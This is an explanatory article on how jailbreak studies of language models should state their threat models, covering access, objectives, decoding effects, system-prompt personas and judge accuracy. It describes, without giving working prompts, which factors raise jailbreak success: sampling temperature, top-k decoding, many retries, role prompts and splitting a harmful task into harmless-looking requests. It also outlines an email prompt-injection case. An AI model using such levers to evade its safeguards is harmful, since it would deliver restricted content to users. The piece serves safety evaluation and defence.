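# Threat models for jailbreaking text-only language models: access, objectives and scope

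## Jailbreaks and what a threat model must state

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce output its developer trained it to withhold, such as instructions for building a weapon. A large research literature covers jailbreaks and defences against them. Most of these papers report an attack success rate, usually the share of harmful requests for which an attack worked. To interpret that rate, a reader has to know what system the researchers attacked, what they could send to it and observe about it, and what they counted as success. A threat model specifies all of this, along with the attacks the study excludes.

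### How a model comes to refuse

A large language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols, each represented by an integer. Given a sequence of tokens, called the prompt, the model outputs further tokens that plausibly continue it, based on patterns in its training text. In a deployed chatbot, the prompt usually combines the user's message with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions from the application's developer. Willison (2025), in the blog series *Prompt injection*, points out that the model receives all of this as a single sequence of integers, which removes any boundary between the developer's instructions and everything else.

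A model trained only on ordinary text will continue a harmful request much as it continues any other. Developers therefore add safety training, also called safety alignment. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's responses and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred ones more likely. After safety training, the model usually refuses harmful requests. *SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) quotes the stock wording: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request."

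Safety training changes which continuations are likely, but it does not reliably delete what the model learned earlier, and it covers a narrower range of inputs than the earlier training did. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace one family of jailbreaks to inputs that the model can process but safety training did not cover. They trace another to conflicts between safety training and the model's other training, above all its training to follow the user's instructions.

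In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight models with publicly available weights, first as written and then after applying known jailbreak techniques. The share of responses that violated the benchmark's safety standard rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. About one plain request in nine drew a violating response without any attack, so a harmful response is not by itself evidence of a jailbreak. The size of the effect varied a good deal between models, and three of the five larger ones gave fewer violating responses under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues list several possible reasons, including errors by the automated judge and models that refuse anything resembling a jailbreak, whatever it asks for.

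### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and altered weights

Vassilev and colleagues classify jailbreaking as a direct prompting attack, meaning that the attacker is the system's primary user and attacks by sending it queries. The attacker's aim is to get around the developer's restrictions on the model's output.

Prompt injection, in the sense Willison defends, involves a third party. In his standard example, an assistant reads and sends email for its owner, and a stranger sends the owner a message containing an instruction to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. The assistant may carry out the instruction because instructions and data arrive in the same token sequence. The owner is the victim, and the harm comes from the assistant following a stranger's instruction. Safety training would not normally suppress the output, since forwarding sales figures is an ordinary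 office task. Willison therefore warns that a detector trained on jailbreaks may miss the stranger's email.

The two attacks also need different access. A jailbreaker needs query access to the model, while the email attacker needs control over a document or message that the model will later read. Vassilev and colleagues list this control as a separate capability, which they call resource control.

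Not everyone uses the terms this way. MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains public catalogues of attack techniques, files both situations under prompt injection. Its *Direct* entry covers an adversary who injects prompts as a user of the model, for instance to generate harmful content, which most papers would call a jailbreak. Its *Indirect* entry covers prompts injected through text or media that the model takes in from a separate data channel, possibly to target an unwitting user, as in the email case. Willison accepts that the categories overlap. Many chat applications put some of their safety rules in the system prompt, and a user who overrides those rules to obtain forbidden output has committed both a jailbreak and a prompt injection. When two papers use the labels differently, it helps to ask who the adversary is and what they want.

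An adversary can also change the model instead of the prompt. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can train the model further until it stops refusing. Vassilev and colleagues call this fine-tuning circumvention and classify it separately from prompting attacks. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak* entry, however, includes "modifying model weights or safety mechanisms" alongside adversarial prompting. Most research papers use the narrower meaning. Maple and colleagues define a jailbreak as a prompt and leave weight modification out of their benchmark. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", 2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, excludes fine-tuning by the attacker and pre-filling, where the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply. Its stated aim is to concentrate on jailbreaks that arise from the model's own behaviour.

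The narrower meaning of "jailbreak", which covers only prompts, is better for measurement. A person who can retrain a model does not need to search for a prompt, so a low success rate for prompts is not evidence of safety against that person. This matters most for models with public weights. Even if a study shows that such a model resists every prompt in a test set, someone with a copy and some computing time could still retrain it to stop refusing.

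An attacker who can tamper with training data may plant a word or phrase that later works as a universal jailbreak, as Vassilev and colleagues describe. Any user could type this trigger in an ordinary prompt, but it works only because somebody earlier had control of the training data. Whether the attack belongs in a jailbreak study depends on the adversary's access, which the threat model must specify.

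### The five parts of a threat model

For a jailbreak study, a usable threat model covers the target, the objective, the adversary's access, the adversary's limits and the scope.

The target, meaning whatever the adversary attacks, may be a bare model or a model together with its system prompt and the filters that check its input or output. Maple and colleagues design their benchmark to run on either, and they expect systems with such guardrails to resist jailbreaks better than bare models. Results for one are therefore a poor guide to results for the other.

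The objective defines what the adversary wants and what counts as success. Defining it requires a set of goals, each a particular harmful output, and a judge, which is a person, rule or model that decides whether a response fulfils the goal. For example, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a test of seven models, counts a response as a success if the judge labels it either harmful or partial. A study that counted only responses labelled harmful could report a lower success rate from the same responses.

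Access is what the adversary can send and see. With black-box access, the adversary can only send prompts and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signal, such as the probabilities of individual tokens. With white-box access, the adversary has the weights and can compute with them directly.

Limits restrict how the adversary can use that access, by setting how many attempts it gets, how much computing it can use, and whether its prompts must read like natural language. Limits vary independently of access, so two adversaries may both have black-box access to the same chatbot while one gets a single attempt and the other gets a thousand.

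The scope lists the attacks that a study does not consider. Excluding an attack does not weaken the study if the exclusion is stated and the conclusions cover only the attacks considered. For benchmarks that people will use in procurement or regulation, Maple and colleagues say there should also be a stated reason for including or excluding each attack and each hazard.

Other papers divide threat models differently. *SoK* describes the attacker by goals and capabilities, and the defender by capabilities alone. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a threat model three components: a success criterion, a distribution of harmful requests, and a set of "conditions" that covers constraints, resources and information. The division into five mostly breaks down those conditions, which papers tend to specify incompletely.

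Chouldechova and colleagues also supply a short demonstration of what goes wrong when a gap goes unnoticed. Take a model that gives a harmful response to a certain request once in every hundred tries. An adversary with a single try succeeds 1% of the time. If the tries are independent, an adversary with 392 of them succeeds at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98.$$

Changing only the limit, with the same model, request and judge, raises the success rate from 1% to 98%.

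The number 392 comes from a real comparison by Huang and colleagues, who tested their own attack against an older one on Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from 2023. They reported success rates of 89% for their attack and 31% for the older one. For their own attack, they drew 392 responses to each request and counted a success if the judge accepted the response that a scoring model had ranked highest. For the older attack, they drew one response per request. The newer attack may still be stronger, but we can't tell from these figures. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have given the older attack 392 chances as well. They add that published papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the accompanying code, so readers may be unable to spot the problem.

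### A typical statement: SelfDefend

Wang and colleagues propose SelfDefend, a defence in which a second language model checks each prompt while the first answers it. Their threat model is a good worked example because it is short and they describe its assumptions as commonly used.

Wang and colleagues consider attacks on a text-based language model, which they treat mathematically as a rule that assigns probabilities to the next token. The adversary can enter arbitrary prompts through the model's interface and aims to get round safety alignment and obtain "harmful, toxic, or objectionable content". A goal, written as a string *G*, is fixed in advance and represents a specific type of harmful content. The adversary looks for the prompt most likely to yield a response that fulfils *G*. A judge decides whether a response does so, and they assume that the judge is accurate. They exclude multimodal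 jailbreaks, which work wholly or partly through images, audio or video.

The threat model assumes black-box access, but its wording sets a minimum more than a maximum. The adversary "requires only" the ability to send prompts and observe outputs, and does "not necessarily need" the model's parameters or training data, so it is unclear whether an adversary who has the weights is covered. The threat model doesn't limit the number of attempts or the budget, or require prompts to be readable. In principle, this makes for a strong standard, since a defence that withstood every possible prompt would also withstand any adversary restricted to some of them. However, no experiment can try every prompt, and no actual judge is always right, so the assumptions of unlimited prompting and a perfect judge will need the closest checking against what a study did.

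Papers from 2026 still use nearly the same statement. *DOUBTPROBE* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), another defence paper, has the closest match. It sets out its threat model under the same three headings as SelfDefend and again assumes a text-only model, black-box access and arbitrary textual prompts.

| | Wang and colleagues | Yin and colleagues | *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* | Maple and colleagues |
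|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Text-based model | Text-only model together with its defence | Model behind a text interface | Text service, with or without guardrails |
| Objective | Response that fulfils a predefined goal | Prompt that passes the defence and yields a harmful response | Response that the judge labels harmful or partial | Response that violates a published safety standard |
| Access | Black-box, as a minimum | Black-box, final outcome only | Black-box, no view of the system prompt | Black-box, no view of the system prompt |
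| Limits | None stated | None stated | Repeated queries allowed, no cap stated | One prompt, no follow-up |
| Left out | Multimodal jailbreaks | Multimodal jailbreaks, poisoned training data, injection through outside content or tools | Anything other than text through the interface | Multimodal and multi-turn attacks, agents, training-time attacks, weight changes |

The remaining differences can change a success rate substantially. Yin and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the prompt gets past the defence and the response is harmful, so their target is the whole defended system, whereas the formal statement in SelfDefend mentions only the model. Maple and colleagues allow one prompt in one stateless exchange. Under their rules, the model in the 1% example would count as broken once in a hundred attempts, while an adversary who can keep asking, as in *Systematic Evaluation*,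 would eventually succeed.

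## Describing the target: the model as a next-token distribution

In the first version of their paper, from March 2024, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, a benchmark of jailbreak attacks and defences, defined the target as a function from text to probabilities. Wang and colleagues repeat the definition in SelfDefend:

$$\text{LLM}: \mathcal{T}^* \to \Delta(\mathcal{T}).$$

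Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the vocabulary, the finite set of tokens that the model can read and write, which can have hundreds of thousands of members. The star means "all finite sequences of", so $\mathcal{T}^*$ contains every possible prompt. $\Delta(\mathcal{T})$ is the set of probability distributions over the vocabulary. Each distribution gives every token a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. The arrow means that the function takes a sequence and returns a distribution. If *P* is a prompt, LLM(*P*) gives each token's probability of coming next.

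Under this definition, the input consists only of tokens, so the threat model excludes images and audio. The output depends only on the token sequence, so the model has no memory between calls. The function is fixed, so the threat model also excludes adversaries who retrain the model.

### From one token to a whole response

Wang and colleagues then write *R* ~ LLM(*P*), meaning that the response *R* is a random draw from LLM(*P*). Taken literally, this is inconsistent, because LLM(*P*) is a distribution over single tokens and *R* is a whole response. In a later version of *JailbreakBench*, Chao and colleagues avoid the mismatch by letting LLM(*P*) stand for the generated text itself, but their definition then leaves out the probabilities.

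What the notation skips is the loop that produces text. As Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, describe it, the model predicts a next token, that token joins the end of the sequence, and the process repeats until the model produces a stop token. The chain rule of probability turns this loop into a distribution over whole responses. Write LLM(*t* | *x*) for the probability that the model gives to token *t* after the sequence *x*. A response *R* made up of the tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$ then has probability

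$$\Pr(R \mid P) = \text{LLM}(\text{end} \mid P, r_1, \dots, r_n)\,\prod_{i=1}^{n} \text{LLM}(r_i \mid P, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, multiplied by the probability of stopping after the last token.

Other papers start from whole responses. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as a distribution over complete strings and derives the next-token probabilities from it. Angell and colleagues define it as a function from input sequences to distributions over output sequences. These definitions agree with the next-token definition as long as generation always ends. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) gives an example in which it doesn't,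 using a model whose vocabulary contains the letters a and b. Once the model has written b, it has no chance of writing a or of stopping, so it writes b forever. Every next-token distribution adds up to 1, yet every finite string containing b has probability zero.

In practice, a cap on response length prevents endless text, but the cap is another setting that a study should report. Angell and colleagues stopped their models after 384 tokens, so a judge couldn't count harmful content that would have come later.

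Once there is a distribution over whole responses, the probability that a particular prompt works has a clear meaning. Let *J*(*R*) be 1 if the judge decides that *R* fulfils the goal and 0 if not. The probability of a jailbreak is the total probability of all the responses that the judge accepts:

$$\theta = \sum_{R} \Pr(R \mid P)\, J(R).$$

An adversary looks for the prompt that makes θ as large as possible. The sum for a given prompt has too many terms to compute, so researchers usually sample some responses and count the harmful ones. This works poorly when harmful responses are rare. If θ is 0.0001, a sample of 500 responses will contain no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

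*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates probabilities that small from only 500 samples. The method draws responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which often produces harmful ones, and weights each response by how likely the original model was to produce it. Making the unsafe version requires altering the model's internal activations, so an outsider testing a closed chatbot could not use this method.

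### How decoding changes the result

The token a model outputs depends on both its next-token distribution and the decoding strategy, the rule for choosing a token from that distribution. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) describe the common strategies in *LLM Jailbreak Oracle*. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Top-*k* sampling draws at random from the *k* most probable tokens, and top-*p* sampling draws from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Temperature can be combined with any of these. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and a temperature below 1 favours the tokens that were already likely.

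A toy model has a vocabulary of four tokens: "Sorry", "Sure", "STEPS" (which stands for the harmful content) and an end token. Given a certain harmful request, the model begins with "Sorry" with probability 0.98 and with "Sure" with probability 0.02. After "Sure", it writes "STEPS" with probability 0.9 and stops with probability 0.1. It always stops after "Sorry" or "STEPS". By the chain rule, the harmful response "Sure STEPS" has probability 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018.

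| Decoding strategy | Probability of starting with "Sure" | Probability of the harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 0 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| Sampling, temperature 2 | 0.125 | 0.094 |
| Top-*p*, *p* = 0.9, temperature 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-*k*, *k* = 2, temperature 1 | 0.02 | 0.018 |

Every row uses the same map from $\mathcal{T}^*$ to $\Delta(\mathcal{T})$. With greedy decoding the model always refuses, so a study that used only greedy decoding would report a success rate of zero. At temperature 2 the odds against "Sure" fall from 49:1 to 7:1, and almost one response in ten is harmful. Top-*p* sampling is random in general, but here "Sorry" alone has more than 0.9 of the probability, so it is the only token that can be sampled. Top-*k* sampling with *k* = 2 can still produce "Sure", however unlikely it is.

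In the toy model, the first token decides whether the model refuses, which is a fair approximation for real models. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the first output token as a proxy for refusal and checks this proxy on cases where a plain harmful request failed but a jailbreak version of it succeeded. In 10.0% of these cases for a Llama model and 5.5% for Gemma 2, the two responses began with the same word, so the proxy cannot distinguish refusal from compliance.

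Real models can also refuse a request once and comply with it later. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, at their software's default temperature of 0.8. With one response per request, none of the requests succeeded. With 100 responses per request, the strictest of their three judges found at least one harmful response for half of the requests. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may provide "probabilistic suppression rather than robust behavioral exclusion".

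They present this as a hypothesis because some of the responses were incoherent text containing words from the request, and nobody had validated the judge on this data. But an informal manual review put the figure at 42%, so incoherent text probably doesn't explain most of the result. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) likewise warns that a harmful prompt may look benign if a tester sees only one response to it.

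The usual way to remove this randomness is to set the temperature to zero, which should amount to greedy decoding, but Angell and colleagues point out that two versions of GPT-4 still gave varying responses at that setting. A single response from a model behind an interface may therefore be a random draw even at temperature zero.

### The jailbreak oracle problem

Usually a study varies the prompt and looks at one response, or a few, to each. Lin, Suri and colleagues, in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, the 2026 conference version of their earlier paper, hold the prompt fixed and ask what the model could say in reply. In their jailbreak oracle problem, the inputs are a model, a prompt *P*, a decoding strategy *D*, a judge and a probability threshold τ. The question is whether any response *R* exists such that

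$$\Pr_D(R \mid P) \geq \tau(|R|) \quad\text{and}\quad J(R) = 1,$$

where |*R*| is the length of the response in tokens.

The threshold depends on length because every long response is improbable. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003, so any fixed threshold high enough to be useful would exclude all long responses. Lin and colleagues instead set the threshold at ε times the average probability of the first *n* tokens of a sampled response, which they estimate from harmless requests. In most of their experiments ε is 0.0001.

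They say this setting corresponds to jailbreaks that may appear once in every 10,000 generations, but their definition doesn't support that reading. If a typical response of some length has probability 0.00003, the threshold for that length is 0.0001 times that, or three in a billion, so a particular response that only just passes would almost never appear.

The threshold can also miss jailbreaks that produce harmful responses often, if each individual response is unlikely. Suppose the threshold is 0.0001 and the toy model can word its harmful answer in 1,000 equally likely ways, each with probability 0.000018. No single response reaches the threshold, so the correct answer to the oracle problem is no, yet 1.8% of the model's responses are harmful. The oracle problem is about whether one sufficiently likely harmful response exists, whereas θ measures how often harmful responses occur, so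 results for one should not be used to draw conclusions about the other.

Checking whether a model can give a harmful response to a prompt is easy under greedy decoding, because there is only one possible response. But top-*k* sampling with *k* = 10 allows 10²⁰ different 20-token responses. Lin and colleagues built a search program, BOA, that first samples ten responses. If none is harmful, it explores less likely continuations for up to ten minutes per prompt.

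They ran BOA on eight models with public weights, using 128 harmful requests and each model's default decoding. BOA found a jailbreak for 7.0% of the requests on Llama 2 7B and 95.3% on Vicuna 1.5 7B, both released in 2023. On two models from 2025, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 8B, it found jailbreaks for 34.4% and 21.1% of the requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, it found them for 24.2%, about twice the 11.7% for ordinary sampling limited to the same number of tokens.

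These figures are lower bounds because the search had a time limit. On Llama 3.1 8B, it ran out of time on 69.5% of the 128 requests and finished without finding a jailbreak on only eight. In the 2025 version, Lin and colleagues gave an earlier form of BOA 25 minutes per request on a different set of 90 requests, and it found jailbreaks for 52.2% of them on the same model.

Decoding had a large effect. When Lin and colleagues switched Llama 3.1 8B from its default top-*p* sampling to top-*k* sampling, BOA found jailbreaks for more than 90% of the requests, even with *k* as low as 5. Their explanation, which matches the toy model, is that top-*p* sampling may leave only refusals available, while top-*k* sampling always keeps some alternatives. For 30 of the 128 requests, BOA found a jailbreak only after they changed the default settings. They suspect that safety training has overfitted to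 those defaults. A discovery rate of 90% means that harmful responses were reachable for 90% of the requests, though a user who sent those requests might still rarely receive one.

Lin and colleagues also tested prompts from existing attacks. On Qwen 3 8B, one attack's prompts succeeded 13.3% of the time with greedy decoding, but BOA found harmful responses to 46.9% of them. For another attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 25.0% and 39.1%. An attack that appears to fail under greedy decoding may therefore have made a harmful response much easier to find.

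A model defended with latent adversarial training, which trains it to withstand disturbances to its internal activations, was less sensitive. BOA found no jailbreaks for it under default decoding and found them for only 2.3% of requests under top-*k* sampling.

BOA reads the probability of each token, so it can't run through an ordinary chat window. It also handles only single exchanges. Lin and colleagues regard it as a tool for finding failures. A search that finds nothing does not prove the model is safe.

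### From the model to the deployed system

A chatbot service builds the token sequence that the model receives. It first places the user's message in a chat template, a fixed layout with markers that show which text came from the user and which from the assistant. Angell and colleagues note that safety training is closely tied to this template. The service also adds the system prompt and any earlier turns of the conversation. Many current models then write hidden reasoning before the reply that the user sees. The service may also filter inputs and outputs.

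None of this appears in the map from $\mathcal{T}^*$ to $\Delta(\mathcal{T})$, and it can change the results. Chao and colleagues warn that differences in tokenization, sampling methods and system prompts can each produce highly variable results, so they built a standard testing pipeline. They describe some defences as wrappers around a model, and SelfDefend also fits that description.

A definition of the whole system should start from the user's message, *u*. Let *s* be the system prompt, *h* the conversation so far, and *c*(*s*, *h*, *u*) the full sequence that the template makes from them. The model writes hidden reasoning *z* and then a reply *r*. Let *a* be the probability that the input filter accepts the message, and *b* the probability that the output filter lets the reply through. For any reply other than the filters' own refusal message,

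$$\Pr(r \mid u) = a(h,u)\; b(h,u,r) \sum_{z} \Pr_D\big(z, r \mid c(s,h,u)\big).$$

When a filter blocks something, the user gets a standard refusal, which has the rest of the probability. The target is now a map from $\mathcal{T}^*$ to $\Delta(\mathcal{T}^*)$ that takes a message to a distribution over whole replies, with the decoding strategy, system prompt and conversation held fixed.

Under this definition, the adversary chooses *u* and influences *h* through earlier messages, but does not choose the full sequence that reaches the model. The bare map accepts every token sequence, including ones that contain the template's markers, which a service normally prevents users from entering. A prompt that works on the bare model may therefore be impossible to submit to the product. The sum over *z* covers the many lines of hidden reasoning that can lead the model to the same reply, none of which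 the user sees.

The effect of a filter on the probability of a jailbreak is easy to calculate. If an output filter catches nine in ten of the toy model's harmful replies, *b* is 0.1 for those replies, and the probability of receiving one falls from 1.8% to 0.18%. The effect of a system prompt is harder to predict, because it changes the sequence from which the model generates everything else.

When a tester runs a local copy of a model, one sentence can describe the target completely: "The target is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with its official chat template, no system prompt, top-*p* sampling with *p* = 0.9 at temperature 0.6, responses of up to 384 tokens, and no filters." A tester of a commercial chatbot often cannot find out the system prompt or the filters, and the company may change them without notice. In that case, the description should include the product's name, the dates of testing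 and a list of what the tester did not know. If the service lets users set the temperature, the adversary partly controls decoding, and the threat model should list this under access.

### What happens when only the system prompt changes

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, measured how much one of these components matters. They argue that papers usually treat the attack success rate as a function of the model *m* and the attack *a*, and that it should be written as ASR(*m*, *a*, *s*), where *s* is the operational state that earlier context puts the model in. That context could include a long conversation, but they varied only the system prompt in their experiments.

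Park and colleagues tested seven models with public weights, all from 2023 or 2024, in six states. One state had no added persona, and the other five used system prompts that described a personality, such as a conscientious or an anxious person. None of these system prompts mentioned safety. They used one black-box, one grey-box and one white-box attack, preparing each without a persona and then sending the same attack prompts to the model in all six states. The tests used 50 harmful requests, temperature zero and GPT-4 as the judge. Without an attack, none of the requests succeeded in any state.

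No persona was consistently safer or riskier. The largest change was for Llama 2 7B under the grey-box attack, where the success rate rose from 2% with no persona to 58% with the conscientious one. Under the white-box attack, the same persona made no difference to that model, and the rate stayed at 16%. System prompts could also protect a model. For Llama 3.1 8B under the white-box attack, the rate fell from 54% with no persona to 2% with an agreeable one.

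In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one persona gave a higher success rate than no persona. This count makes personas look more effective than they were, because each combination had five chances to beat a single baseline, and in nine of the 18 the largest increase was four percentage points or less, which is one or two requests out of 50. The large changes are concentrated in a few combinations.

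Personality descriptions are unusual system prompts, so Park and colleagues also tried 15 role prompts that members of the public had shared online, again with the grey-box attack. On Llama 2 13B, the attack succeeded 14% of the time with no role, and its success rate with a role ranged from 4% for a performance engineer to 64% for a philosophy tutor. On Llama 2 7B, the rate was 2% with no role, and all 15 roles raised it, with a creative writing coach raising it to 86%. These are plausible instructions for a real application, so a developer could weaken a model's defences unintentionally.

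The size of the effect depended heavily on the requests. When Park and colleagues ran the grey-box attack on Llama 2 7B with two other sets of harmful requests, the success rate was 0% in all six states. They used a different judge for these tests, one that looks for stock refusal phrases, but this probably doesn't explain the result, because the success rate on the original 50 requests still rose from 2% to 56% with the same kind of judge. On a larger set of 520 requests from the same source as the original 50, the conscientious persona also raised the rate, from 1.5% to 53.9%.

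The system prompt's effect also depended on the decoding temperature. For the grey-box attack on Llama 2 7B, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the success rate with no persona from 2% to 20% and shrank the differences between persona states. Under the white-box attack, success rates were instead similar across states at temperature 0 and differed more at higher temperatures.

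## Stating the objective: the harmful goal, the judge and the probability of success

An adversary with a particular harmful output in mind wants the prompt that is most likely to produce it. In the first version of JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues write this objective as

$$\sup_{P \in \mathcal{T}^*} \; \Pr_{R \sim \text{LLM}(P)}\big[\text{JUDGE}(R, G) = \text{True}\big].$$

Here the judge takes the goal string *G* along with the response *R* and returns true or false. "Sup" is short for supremum, the smallest number that the probability never exceeds, whatever prompt *P* the adversary sends.

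A supremum differs from a maximum in that no prompt has to reach it. Sequences in $\mathcal{T}^*$ can be arbitrarily long, so there may be no best prompt. If longer and longer prompts worked with probability 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, the supremum would be 1 even though every prompt sometimes failed. Real models accept a limited number of tokens, so the number of prompts is finite and a best one exists. Nobody could find it by trying them all, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens each.

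An experiment therefore gives only a lower bound on the supremum of the success probability over prompts. If one prompt works half the time, the supremum is at least 0.5, apart from sampling error. A thousand failed prompts don't give an upper bound, because the next one might work. This matters most for papers about defences, which often report a low success rate on the tested prompts as though it applied to all prompts.

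Under deterministic decoding, each prompt has only one response, so the probability is either 0 or 1. The supremum is then 1 if any prompt works and 0 if none does, and the objective becomes a search problem:

$$\text{find } P \in \mathcal{T}^* \text{ such that } \text{JUDGE}(\text{LLM}(P), G) = \text{True}.$$

The later version of JailbreakBench gives only this form, which suits its experiments because they use temperature zero and cut responses off at 150 tokens. A study that uses the search form with random decoding should state how often a prompt must work to count as successful.

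### What a fixed goal leaves out

JailbreakBench has 100 goals, ten in each of ten categories such as fraud, malware and disinformation. Chao and colleagues took 45 from earlier collections and wrote the other 55. They had found that many existing collections contained duplicates and requests no model could fulfil, so they chose goals that are distinct and achievable in text.

The choice of goals affects the success rate, so a threat model should specify which list of goals it uses. One black-box attack on Vicuna succeeded for 58% of the new goals and 83% of those from AdvBench, an older collection. The AdvBench figure represents only 15 successes out of 18 goals, and Chao and colleagues think the mix of categories probably explains such gaps.

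Fixing the goal in advance also means that the judge checks only whether the response fulfils *G*. If the adversary asks for malware and the model replies with a racist tirade, the attack has failed under this objective, even though the response is harmful.

A more serious gap is that a judge can miss harm assembled from several harmless-looking answers. One of JailbreakBench's goals concerns a fake charity, which needs much of what a real one does, including a fundraising letter and a budget. A fraudster could request these separately, and a judge that saw one response at a time would return false for each, though together they might fulfil *G*. In symbols, JUDGE($R_i$, *G*) can be false for every response $R_i$ while JUDGE($R_1 R_2 \dots R_n$, *G*) is true.

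It is debatable whether a fraudster who gets a model to write a fundraising letter has jailbroken it. The developer never trained the model to refuse such requests, so the fraudster has not bypassed any safeguard. A study can reasonably exclude these cases, but it then can't conclude from a low jailbreak success rate that the model gives no help with fraud.

The objective also treats each goal separately, so an adversary may use a different prompt for each. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across many goals. Let θ(*P*, *G*) be the probability that prompt *P* fulfils goal *G*, and let *a* be a fixed recipe that turns any goal into a prompt. For *n* goals, the two objectives are

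$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sup_{P}\, \theta(P, G_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sup_{a}\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \theta\big(a(G_i), G_i\big).$$

The universal objective, on the right, can't exceed the one on the left, because every *a*($G_i$) is one of the prompts over which the left-hand side takes its supremum. The gap can be wide. If 100 goals each have one prompt that always works, and each prompt depends on wording specific to its goal, the left-hand side is 100% while the best recipe might reach only 1%.

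One of Chao and colleagues' baselines was a universal jailbreak, a fixed template that members of the public shared online. It succeeded for 90% of the goals on Vicuna and for none on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Chao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had patched its models against the template because it was so popular. A universal jailbreak saves an adversary a lot of work, but a developer can also block it for every goal at once.

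In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, defines "universal" more strictly, reserving it for jailbreaks that let a user carry out a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model. The user needs accurate information each time, whereas an ordinary success might be a single toxic remark. A success rate for single responses is a poor guide to whether a jailbreak can support the whole process. If a project takes 20 correct answers and each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.9, the chance of getting all 20 without a retry is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

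Davies's institute had found jailbreaks in every frontier system it tested. With success rates at 100%, the effort required still distinguished one system from another. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, and the time required for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026 by the safety non-profit FAR.AI, takes a similar approach, estimating the cost of finding a universal jailbreak in four frontier models.

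### How often judges are wrong

The formal objective treats the judge's verdict as the truth, and SelfDefend's threat model explicitly assumes that the judge is accurate. Chao and colleagues tested this assumption for six judges. They collected 200 jailbreak prompts with the models' responses. Three experts labelled each pair, agreeing about 95% of the time, and the majority label counted as correct. They then added 100 benign examples that resemble harmful ones.

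| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless responses that the judge labels as jailbreaks, and the false negative rate is the share of jailbreaks that it misses. String matching looks for stock refusal phrases and counts any response without one as a jailbreak. Llama Guard, its successor and the HarmBench classifier are language models trained to label content, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B are general models prompted to act as judges.

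The percentages imply that about 110 of the 300 items were harmful and 190 were not. Llama 3 70B therefore made 28 mistakes and GPT-4 made 29, a negligible difference. Chao and colleagues chose Llama 3 70B for their benchmark because its weights are public, whereas OpenAI could change GPT-4 at any time. String matching looks poor by the same arithmetic, because a judge that called every response harmless would have been right 63% of the time.

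Some of the false positives from string matching come from the benign examples, since a helpful answer to an innocent question contains no refusal. But Park and colleagues found much the same problem with responses to harmful requests alone. On 100 of these responses, a keyword judge agreed with the majority of three experts 62% of the time and had a false positive rate of 53.2%. GPT-4 agreed 92% of the time and had a false positive rate of 4.8%. Both judges missed 13.2% of the jailbreaks.

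Researchers still identify jailbreaks by checking for refusal phrases because the method is free and instant. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses it as the primary metric for about 215,000 responses, alongside a language-model judge. The paper counts any response of at least ten characters as a jailbreak, even an off-topic one, unless it is an error message or contains one of 30 refusal phrases.

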